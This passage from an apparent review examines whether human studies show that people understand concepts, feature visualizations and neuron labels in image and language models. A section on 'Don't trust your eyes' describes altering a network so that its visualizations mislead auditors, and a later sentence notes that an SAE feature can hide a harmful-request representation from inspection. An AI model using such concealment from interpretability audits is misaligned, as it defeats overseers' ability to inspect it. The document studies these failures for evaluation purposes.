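| A second cluster of beach volleyball | 15 | 15 | 50% |

The concept, the example photographs and the participants' understanding are the same in every row. With the snow leopard, the score is perfect even though half the answers come from people who would wrongly count indoor matches as members. Their mistake shows up with the indoor photographs. In the last row, everyone has to guess, even those who described the cluster correctly, because the network has split one recognisable kind of scene in two.

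The same reasoning gives a rough way to read the real scores. If a share $k$ of the answers comes from people who know the difference and the rest are guesses, accuracy is

$$a = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

For the purest SeLa clusters, $k$ is about 98 per cent with random non-members and 44 per cent with similar ones. For clusters in the lowest purity band, the corresponding figures are 44 and 11 per cent. These figures are approximate because the formula is exact only if nobody is systematically misled.

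A low score with similar non-members can mean either that people missed a real difference or that there was little difference to find. Laina and colleagues found that the nearest cluster often showed a very similar or identical concept, because each method had produced three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels. Several pure clusters scored poorly for this reason, although they were easy to interpret. The researchers therefore warn against judging a cluster's coherence by the harder test alone.

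Participants' agreement with one another suggests that the boundary between neighbouring clusters was clear in some images and invisible in others. For the purest MoCo clusters in the harder test, accuracy was 74.8 per cent and the agreement coefficient was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. If all the pairs of images had been equally difficult, that accuracy would have produced a coefficient of only about 0.25. The coefficient would be about 0.5 if participants found half the pairs obvious and guessed on the rest.

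The test also gave people little help in finding the concept's boundary. All ten example images were members, so participants had no labelled example of what the concept left out. The researchers note that the two volleyball clusters are easy to tell apart when examples from both are side by side. Someone who has only seen beach matches has no particular reason to think that the beach matters. Laina and colleagues suggest including labelled non-members in future tests, which could reveal whether people can learn the boundary once they have evidence about it.

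Explanations that use exemplars have the same limitation. A reader who sees nine photographs of beach volleyball may correctly name the sport and then wrongly expect the concept to be active for an indoor match.

### Concepts that software finds inside an image classifier

Laina and colleagues studied clusters of whole photographs, but explaining a single decision usually requires smaller concepts, such as the wheels of a truck. Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), introduced ACE, a method that finds these smaller concepts automatically. ACE cuts photographs of a class into segments, groups segments that the network represents similarly, and keeps the groups that matter for the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues reported that their experiments with people confirmed that the groups were coherent and meaningful.

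As with whole photographs, how much such a result shows depends on the alternatives. Among segments showing truck wheels, a patch of beach is an easy intruder to spot, but a truck's windscreen is harder because the participant has to see that the concept is wheels and not trucks in general. In *CRAFT* (2022), which presents another automatic method, 73 participants looked for this harder kind of intruder, taken from a different concept of the same class. Each person searched 15 sets of images from the method's concepts and 15 from narrower sub-concepts, so that differences between participants would not bias the comparison between the two.

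People can still find the intruder without having found the right concept. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question from its study in which five images show animals, and the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Participants will answer correctly whether they think the concept is "mammals" or "light-coloured animals".

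The study compared two classifiers that have to base their decisions on a small set of concepts learned without labels. One was the researchers' own model, LCBM, and the other an earlier model called BotCL. Seventy-two people each answered 18 questions, half of them about each model. The questions were of three kinds:

- In the intruder questions, participants looked for the one image among five that did not belong. They could answer "None", which counted as wrong.
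- In the completion questions, they saw four images of a concept and chose another that belonged with them. The wrong options came from other concepts that the same model had learned on the same dataset.
- In the naming questions, they described a set of images in one or two words or wrote "no pattern".

Participants did better on LCBM's concepts than on BotCL's in all three tasks. De Santis and colleagues report that accuracy was up to 25 per cent higher for finding intruders and up to 64 per cent higher for completing sets. The names that different people gave to a concept were also more alike, by up to 0.35 on a similarity scale computed by a language model. These gains are relative to BotCL rather than to guessing, so they show that LCBM's concepts were easier to recognise, but not how well people understood either model's concepts. The completion questions are the more demanding test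 of a concept's boundary, because the wrong options show something else that the same model has learned.

### Agreement and distinctness

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether people describe a concept in the same way and whether they describe different concepts differently. Fifty-eight people took part in a comparison of three automatic methods: ACE, MCD (2023) and the researchers' own, ConEx. On each trial, participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to find the match among five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by ten typical examples. They also marked which candidates they found recognisable and described those in one or two words.

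The researchers turned each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept, and should be high. Overlap is the average similarity between descriptions of different concepts in a class, and should be low. If everyone describes both a truck's tyres and its hubcaps as "wheel", agreement is perfect, but the descriptions don't distinguish the two concepts.

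| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people found recognisable | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure. The difference between agreement and overlap was 0.24 for ConEx, but only 0.08 for MCD and 0.07 for ACE. So for MCD and ACE, two people's descriptions of the same concept were hardly more alike than descriptions of different concepts of the same class.

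A concept can seem recognisable without being easy to tell from its neighbours. Participants found 62 per cent of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched only 34 per cent correctly. MCD had the highest overlap of the three, which would make it hard to choose between candidates from one class. This resembles the result for neighbouring clusters, where people understood the theme but not where one cluster ended and the next began. ACE had more correct matches than MCD but fewer recognisable concepts, although the difference in recognisability could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

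The matching scores are hard to compare with a guessing rate because participants could select up to three of the five candidates, or none. Someone who always picked one at random would be right 20 per cent of the time, but someone who always picked three would score 60 per cent if a selection counted as correct whenever it included the right candidate. The comparison between methods is more reliable because every participant judged all three methods under the same rules.

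ConEx had an advantage, however, because its concepts begin as short descriptions, which people can be expected to recognise and agree on. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for a class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a second program looks for them in the photographs. ConEx discards attributes that it rarely finds or that cover too little of the object, then computes a direction in the classifier's representation for each of the rest. ACE instead starts from groups of segments that the network represents similarly, and people may have no word for what those segments share. Elisha and colleagues also checked ConEx's directions against the network. For the classifier ResNet-50, the average similarity between a concept's direction and the representations of new segments showing that concept was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for ACE. This is evidence that the network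 represents concepts such as floppy ears consistently, but a network may also rely on patterns that GPT-4o would never list, and ConEx cannot find those.

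## Do pictures of what a unit responds to help people predict its activity?

In experiments from 2020 and 2021, feature visualizations helped people predict a unit's activity no more than ordinary photographs did, and often less. Many researchers have relied on these synthetic images to study what units respond to. Because a program computes them from the network itself, they aren't limited to concepts that a language model can name, as ConEx is, or to what a collection of photographs contains, as exemplars are.

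### How a program computes the image

The method that these experiments tested comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. The program starts from random noise. It computes the gradient, which gives the amount by which the unit's activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats this step many times. If $x$ is the image and $a(x)$ the activation, each step is

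$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla a(x),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. When the unit is a channel, $a(x)$ is its average activation over all regions of the image.

A unit that looks at a row of only five pixels shows why researchers expected the result to reveal causes. Suppose its weights are 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1, so that

$$a(x) = x_1 + x_2 - x_4 - x_5.$$

The gradient is the list of weights, so each step brightens the first two pixels, darkens the last two and leaves the middle one unchanged. After enough steps, the image is white on the left and black on the right, while the middle pixel still has its random starting value. In photographs, pixels next to bright ones tend to be bright, so nearly all exemplars of the same unit might have a bright middle pixel. Someone who saw only the exemplars could wrongly conclude that the middle pixel affects the unit's activity. *Feature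 Visualization* makes the same argument about real units.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image does, so different starting noise can lead to different images. The basic procedure also tends to produce images that look like noise to people. Researchers therefore add regularization, which favours images with more natural structure. In its simplest form, the program maximizes

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

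where $R(x)$ is a penalty that is high when, for example, neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. But people choose the penalty, so an image may look meaningful partly because of $R$ and not because of the unit.

Even with regularization, the images are unlike anything the network normally processes. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that their synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as the most strongly activating photographs. When they stopped the program as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs, the images had little contrast and showed almost nothing recognizable.

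### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested how well people could use the synthetic images to predict a unit's response to photographs. On each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They had to pick the strongly activating one. In some blocks of trials, the screen also showed nine synthetic reference images with very high activation and nine with very low activation. In other blocks the references were photographs, and in a third condition there were none.

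Ten people familiar with image networks took part in the first experiment. They worked in a darkened room without a time limit and learned after each trial whether they were right. The 45 channels came from nine layers. The researchers drew 36 at random and picked the other nine because they seemed easy to interpret.

Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and close to 50 per cent without references, so the synthetic references clearly contained useful information. But with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, participants reached 92 per cent and made fewer than half as many errors. They were also more often very confident, and when they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

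The second experiment covered 80 channels and 23 people, of whom 13 had no background in the field. Lay participants did about as well as the others (p = 0.44). This experiment also varied the number of references and whether participants saw weakly activating images at all. Photographs led to better answers in all four arrangements, including these two:

| References on the screen | Correct with synthetic references | Correct with photographs |
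|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The experiment in the second row used the same setup as the first experiment, but the synthetic score was ten points lower, so the exact figure evidently depends on the channels and the people. The finding that people score higher with photographs is more reliable, because researchers from the same group later repeated the test online with 260 crowdworkers, who scored 65 per cent with synthetic references and 84 per cent with photographs.

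Researchers have been suspected of publishing only the most attractive feature visualizations. Participants did score slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for those channels too. Difficulty varied much more between individual channels. Easy channels mostly responded to clear object parts or shapes. Difficult ones often had very diverse references, as a polysemantic unit might, or references with no recognizable concept in common. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic references and nine with photographs, while another channel had the opposite result. These scores are noisy, with ten answers per channel, but it is possible that each kind of image helps with some units.

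Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were. Their average rating was neutral, and a few said the images were exhausting to understand. The researchers said they were often surprised when someone found the right answer.

Using photographs as test images may favor reference photographs, which resemble them more than visualizations do. Borowski and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that people mostly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to test on photographs, but it doesn't settle whether visualizations are better at revealing causes, because participants hardly need to know the causes to do this task. A participant who mistakenly thinks that the wheel unit detects roads will still pick the truck over the beach.

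### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A person who knows what causes a response should be able to predict what happens when the cause disappears. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this. Participants see two copies of a photograph that activates a unit strongly, each with a plain square over a different part, and choose the copy that still activates the unit more. For the wheel unit, one square might cover a truck's wheels and the other its cab. Someone who knows that the unit responds to wheels would choose the copy with the cab covered, while someone who thinks it detects trucks in general would have trouble choosing.

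The side of each square was 40 per cent of the image's width. A program tried all possible positions and kept the one that left the activation highest and the one that left it lowest. The test used 18 channels of InceptionV1. More than 300 crowdworkers took part, and the analysis included 50 for each of five conditions, all of whom had passed checks on their attention and effort. Participants in four conditions saw nine strongly activating references:

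- synthetic images
- photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit

The fifth group saw no references and scored 60 per cent. People with synthetic references scored 67 per cent, and the other three groups scored between 66 and 67. All four kinds of reference helped a little, but synthetic images had no detectable advantage over the rest. The mixture was no better than either kind alone, although the argument for using both is that they complement each other.

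The group without references beat the 50 per cent guessing rate because a square over the main object often lowers the activation, whichever unit it is. A person who always chose the copy in which the main object was most visible would score about 63 per cent. The same rule scored 70 per cent when three of the researchers chose the main object by majority vote. So a person who knew nothing about the unit could match or exceed the average participant who had seen nine images of what it responds to.

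The size of the benefit is easier to judge with a version of the formula for the learnability test. Suppose people know the answer in a share $k$ of the trials, and otherwise do as well as people without references, who are right with probability $b$. Their accuracy is then

$$a = k + b(1-k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

With synthetic references, $k$ is (0.67 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 18 per cent. By this estimate, participants got the answer from the visualizations in roughly one trial in six.

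Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, even though they had designed it and knew the method well. The task itself may explain more. In some pairs the two squares had similar effects on the activation, and people generally did better when the effects differed more. The squares were also too large to separate neighbouring causes, such as a dog's eye and the rest of its face, which visualizations are supposed to help people distinguish. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit for understanding causes, but a finer test might still find a small one.

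### Different paths through the network

Participants might not have understood the visualizations, or the visualizations might not show what makes a unit respond to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated the second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes* by examining the network instead of testing people.

They first showed that a unit's visualizations can be unrelated to how it responds to photographs. They altered InceptionV1 so that its last layer responded to photographs almost as before, but visualizations of its units showed arbitrary images, such as the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The alteration worked because the synthetic images produced during visualization are so unlike photographs that a network can process the two differently. Even a simple classifier can distinguish them more than 99 per cent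 of the time. An auditor who trusted the altered network's visualizations would reach false conclusions about it.

Few networks are likely to contain a deliberate deception, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so its correct interpretation is known. A good visualization of the "cat" unit should contain features of cats, such as paws, and should activate the same units in earlier layers that cat photographs do.

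For each layer, the researchers measured whether two images rank the layer's units in a similar order, from least to most active. They then put the similarity between photographs and visualizations of the same class on a scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the similarity between a class's photographs and its visualizations, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.1, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization 0.2. The score is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.25. A score of 1 means the visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles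 them no more than aeroplane photographs do.

The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. So the visualizations activated the right unit at the end, but mostly through different units from those that photographs activate. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a good drawing of a cat can have unusual colours and textures. The mismatch is more serious in the middle layers, where units are supposed to detect parts of objects, because a visualization of a cat should share those parts with a photograph of one.

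This check covered one method and the units of one layer, so it doesn't show how visualizations of intermediate units, like those in the experiments with people, would score. But it may explain why photographs were more helpful. If a synthetic image activates a unit through patterns that seldom occur in photographs, even a person who fully understands the image may predict the unit's response to photographs poorly.

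### What the extremes of a function leave out

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that shows only the images that activate a unit most and least. Suppose that a unit's activation can range from 0 to 10, and that someone knows which image produces each extreme. For a new photograph, they can always guess 5 and be wrong by at most 5. Without further knowledge of the unit, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because for any strategy there is a possible unit with the same extremes for which some prediction is off by at least 5. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help. A better guarantee is possible only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight line that depends on a single number.

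The proof is about the worst case, and real units are evidently easier to predict, since participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82 per cent of the time. But they were choosing between photographs from opposite ends of the activation range, and images that produce extreme activations, whether synthetic or real, are much less helpful for predicting activity in the middle of the range.

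Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualizations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming what a unit does. Someone who sees a wheel in a visualization can hypothesize that the unit responds to wheels, then test this on photographs.

### Newer visualizations

Developers of newer methods have tried to make the synthetic images more natural. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), by Fel and colleagues, introduced MACO, a method that treats an image as a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. Each pattern has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO keeps the magnitudes fixed and changes only the phases, so the program can move the patterns but cannot make them unnaturally strong. This constraint partly replaces the regularization used in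 older methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on MACO, describes the earlier methods as dependent on tricks and hard to apply to deeper networks, and reports that MACO gives better results and works on large modern networks.

The networks still differ in how easy their units are to understand. In tests of visualizations by Fel and colleagues, participants found a vision transformer, the type of network behind most recent image models, harder to interpret than two older convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

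Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) address the worry about different paths more directly in *VITAL*. Their method guides the synthetic image to match the feature statistics of real images, and gives weight to the parts of the network relevant to the unit. They designed it to avoid the artefacts and repeated patterns common in older visualizations. An image that matches the feature statistics of real images should also activate the earlier layers more as photographs do, and the similarity check could test this.

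Neither method removes the mathematical limit, because both still search for images that activate a unit strongly. More natural images might still help people predict the activity of the units that networks actually learn. Colin and colleagues used MACO in their 2026 experiments, but they showed participants each MACO image together with nine exemplars and their heatmaps, so nobody can tell from the scores how much the synthetic image contributed. Even with MACO, they warned participants in the instructions that the computer-generated images could look "a little bizarre or unnatural".

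### How much of the score comes from elimination

People choosing between two photographs can answer correctly by ruling out the wrong one, as the control experiment by Colin and colleagues showed. In their example, the weakly activating reference images show that a unit does not detect corn, so a participant can reject a test photograph of corn without knowing what the unit does detect. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment had already described this strategy.

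A condition without any references can't show whether participants answer by elimination, because it also removes the images they would need to do so. The control experiment therefore kept the weakly activating references and made only the strongly activating ones uninformative. It included 2,480 trials with 62 participants for ResNet-50 and 1,840 trials with 46 participants for ViT-B/32, enough that chance is unlikely to explain either score.

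The table sets these baselines against the scores that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had reported in their 2023 comparison of nine models.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with strongly activating references | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with nearly uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

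Subtraction turns ResNet-50's lead of 3 points into a lead of 3.4 points for ViT-B/32. (Colin and colleagues give the difference for ViT-B/32 as 27 points, possibly because they started from an unrounded score.)

But subtraction favours a network with a low baseline. Better references could add at most 40 points to the score for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. The last row adjusts for this by applying the formula for $k$, with the score on nearly uninformative references as $b$. ResNet-50 is then only a fraction ahead. The formula assumes that elimination works equally often whether or not people understand the unit, which might not be true.

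The baselines are also uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 58.1 to 62.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 51.3 to 55.9 per cent for ViT-B/32. Even if the published scores were exact, they could exceed the baselines by 21.0 to 24.9 points for ResNet-50 and by 24.1 to 28.7 points for ViT-B/32. Because these ranges overlap, the control experiment is only weak evidence that people understand ViT-B/32 better, though it is good evidence that the original 3-point lead meant little.

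Elimination could also have inflated the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues showed strongly activating photographs alongside weakly activating photographs, and a photograph of corn is probably easier to use for elimination than a synthetic image computed to suppress the unit. The occlusion task largely avoids this problem, because participants saw no weakly activating references and chose between two copies of the same photograph. Photographs and synthetic images were about equally helpful in that task. But elimination can't explain the whole advantage in the earlier task. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they still did better with a photograph, scoring 73 per cent compared with about 65 per cent for a synthetic image.

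## Can people put a learned concept into words?

People can usually describe a learned concept well enough for someone else to recognise its typical members. They have more trouble describing where the concept ends, and so do the language models that now often write the descriptions. This matters because explanations of a model mostly use words, and someone who reads that a classifier relied on "wheels" may never see the photographs that the word describes.

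### Replacing the examples with a phrase

Laina and colleagues measured how well a short phrase conveys a cluster. As in their learnability test, participants chose which of two new images belonged to the cluster, and the wrong option was a random image. But they saw only the phrase instead of ten images from the cluster. The share of correct answers is the cluster's describability. Each participant could do only one task per cluster per day, so that nobody would learn the cluster from the test images.

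A low score can mean that the cluster has no clear theme or that the description is bad. To help separate these causes, the researchers tested two descriptions, one by a person and one by a program. The program first wrote a caption for every image. It then chose the caption $s$ with the lowest value of

$$\bar{d}_{\text{in}}(s) - \bar{d}_{\text{out}}(s),$$

where $\bar{d}_{\text{in}}$ is the average difference in meaning between $s$ and the other captions in the cluster, and $\bar{d}_{\text{out}}$ is the average difference between $s$ and the captions of all other images. For the beach volleyball cluster, "a person outdoors" might have values of 0.3 and 0.5, which gives −0.2. "People playing volleyball on a beach" might have values of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives −0.6, so the program would choose it. (These numbers are invented.) The second term penalises descriptions that fit the cluster but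 also fit many others.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of the three kinds of evidence. For ImageNet's own categories, the description was the category's name.

| Concepts | Ten example images | Human-written description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa clusters, purity 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| SeLa clusters, purity 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
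| SeLa clusters, purity 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| MoCo clusters, purity 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo clusters, purity 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 92.7 |
| MoCo clusters, purity 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet categories | 99.0 | 95.6 | – |

For clusters with a purity above 0.4, a phrase worked nearly as well as ten images. In every purity band, accuracy with human-written descriptions was at most 3 points lower than with images, and accuracy with automatic descriptions was at most 4 points lower.

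In the lowest band, the two clustering methods gave opposite results. For SeLa, people did better with a phrase than with images. Laina and colleagues explain that a description such as "low quality photo" can be more explicit than a few examples. Someone who sees ten blurry pictures of different things may look for what the things have in common and ignore the blur. But for MoCo, accuracy was 11.5 points lower with human-written descriptions than with images, possibly because the descriptions covered only part of a mixed cluster. Automatic descriptions did a little better than the human-written ones there.

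The names of ImageNet categories were also slightly less helpful than pictures. A name is useful only to someone who knows the word, and ImageNet includes many dog breeds that most people could not identify.

These scores are high partly because a random image is easy to reject. Laina and colleagues ran a stricter test without participants. They entered descriptions of SeLa clusters into an image search engine and checked whether the network sorted the images it returned into the right one of 3,000 clusters. The network did so for 18 per cent of the images found with human-written descriptions and 13 per cent of those found with automatic ones. Both rates are far better than chance, and the search engine or nearly identical clusters probably caused some of the errors. But the results suggest that a description may help people reject a random image and still be too vague to identify one cluster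 among thousands.

### Labels written by language models

A large model has too many units for people to describe one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a procedure that uses language models instead of people to write and test labels. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text along with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short label for the neuron. A language model then uses the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token in other excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

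Suppose a neuron's activations on the six words "the old truck lost a wheel" are 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 10. Given the label "parts of vehicles", the second model might predict 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 and 9, giving a correlation of 0.97. Given the label "vehicles", it might predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 4, giving a correlation of 0.39.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6 per cent, scored 0.8 or higher. Scores rose when more capable models wrote the labels, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label using the neuron's activations on them. Contractors also wrote and rated labels. GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, according to OpenAI's short summary of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. This 2023 comparison shows only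 which labels were better, so the contractors' labels may not have been good either.

Scores may also be low because a polysemantic neuron has no single correct label. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic compared neurons with SAE features in a one-layer language model. One of the researchers scored both without knowing which was which. The rubric covered how confident the annotator was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fit both the activations and their effect on the model's predictions.

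The annotator saw examples from the whole range of activations, because a neuron whose strongest activations share one clear theme often responds to other things when it activates more weakly. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. However, explanations fit a feature's weaker activations less well than its stronger ones.

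Anthropic's language model Claude gave a similar result. It labelled features and neurons, then used the labels to judge which words each one made the model being studied more likely to produce next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The human scores came from one member of the research team and covered 162 features and neurons in a very small model. The difference between features and neurons was still large enough to be convincing, but the exact scores may not apply to other models or annotators.

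### Why a label can sound right and still be wrong

A label can be too broad, so that it covers inputs on which the unit is inactive. It can also be too narrow and leave out inputs on which the unit is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both errors for GPT-4's labels. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on the words that fit the label and on no others. Then

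$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{words that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{words that fit the label}},$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{words that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{words that activate the neuron}}.$$

They randomly chose 300 labels that scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid and removed the rest.

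These labels were among the best-scoring available, but their average precision was 0.64 and their average recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels were still informative, since a label paired with a random neuron had almost no predictive value.

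The original scores missed these errors because they depended on only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. Yet the five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can affect the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the probability is

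$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005.$$

The label could therefore score perfectly in 99.5 per cent of cases. A person who checks it against the neuron's exemplars will make the same mistake, as with the BERT illusion, because every exemplar fits.

Across the 300 labels, a label's score barely correlated with its precision and recall (−0.1). But all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

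The labels also did little to help find the neurons that carry a concept. Huang and colleagues trained a probe to detect a label's concept from several neurons. They scored it by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The probe scored 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from one layer. The concepts may be spread over so many neurons that almost any 16 contain some information about them.

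Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as their labels suggested. For a neuron labeled "years", they might have the model complete the phrase "The year after 2023 is" while replacing the neuron's activation with its value from a phrase about a different year. If the model used the neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match. They found little or no such effect in tests like this.

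The wording of a label can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues note that whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 depends on the context. Two people can agree that a label is right and still make different predictions from it.

### Text that fits but leaves the feature inactive

If a neuron labeled "days of the week" is inactive on "Thursday", the label is wrong, because the neuron is part of the model and the label only describes it. The same mismatch is harder to interpret in an SAE feature, which is itself an approximation of something in the model. The label may describe that thing correctly while the feature fails to activate when it should.

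In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, the researchers also included an automatically generated label in the request, but the new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because many labels were too general.

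A feature may be inactive on a new text simply because the text is a bad example. To check this, the researchers had people compare single texts with a feature's exemplars without knowing where the texts came from. All the features had labels that worked well in automatic tests.

| Source of the text | Number rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another real exemplar of the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" from the exemplars |
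| New text that had failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the exemplars |
| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

These people understood the exemplars, since they rejected every text that belonged to a different feature. But they could hardly tell the failed texts from real exemplars. If they had used their understanding to predict the feature's activity, they would often have been wrong about these texts, and reading more carefully would not have helped.

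Tian and colleagues estimated how common such features are in an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. So only about 6 per cent of these well-described features had a serious problem. But the researchers had first removed 79 per cent of the features they drew, either because they were too rare or because they often became inactive when the exemplars were shortened. The remaining features may be simpler than most.

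Average sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased in all seven types of SAE compared. Absorption is one possible cause. If a feature for harmful requests is insensitive, an auditor who sees that it is inactive could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent a request as harmful.

Prose that a language model writes directly from another model's activations is even harder to check than a label, which people can at least compare with exemplars. Checking the prose requires an independent test, such as trying new inputs for which the prose implies a clear prediction.

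### Can a language model replace human judges?

Human judges are expensive and do not always agree. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) identifies cost and noisy ratings as the two main challenges in crowdsourced tests of neuron descriptions. Many researchers therefore use one language model to write the labels and another to judge them. The usual test for SAE features has also become simpler, because the judge now only predicts which of a set of new texts will activate the feature, instead of predicting a number for every token.

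*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a method for training SAEs with less splitting and absorption, but it also compares people with GPT-5-mini, which judged how interpretable the features were. Three annotators repeated the whole procedure for 30 features to check the judge. For each feature, they looked at the same highlighted texts as the model that wrote the labels, wrote their own one-sentence label, and marked which of 15 new texts they thought would activate the feature, making 450 predictions each.

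On average, the annotators and GPT-5-mini made the same prediction 97.3 per cent of the time. The interpretability scores from the two sets of predictions had an average correlation of 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators. Jin and colleagues concluded that GPT-5-mini was a suitable substitute for human judges.

The two figures are compatible because near-perfect agreement and a moderate correlation can easily occur together when activations are rare. For example, a person and a model might each judge 15 texts for each of ten features, with only two of the 15 activating the feature. Both might correctly reject every inactive text but sometimes miss active ones.

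| Number of features | Active texts the person misses, per feature | Active texts the model misses, per feature | Disagreements, per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

They disagree on 4 of the 150 texts, so they agree on 97.3 per cent. But each missed 8 of the 20 active texts. Most of the agreement comes from the 130 inactive texts, which were easy to reject. A judge who always answered "inactive" would agree with the person 92 per cent of the time.

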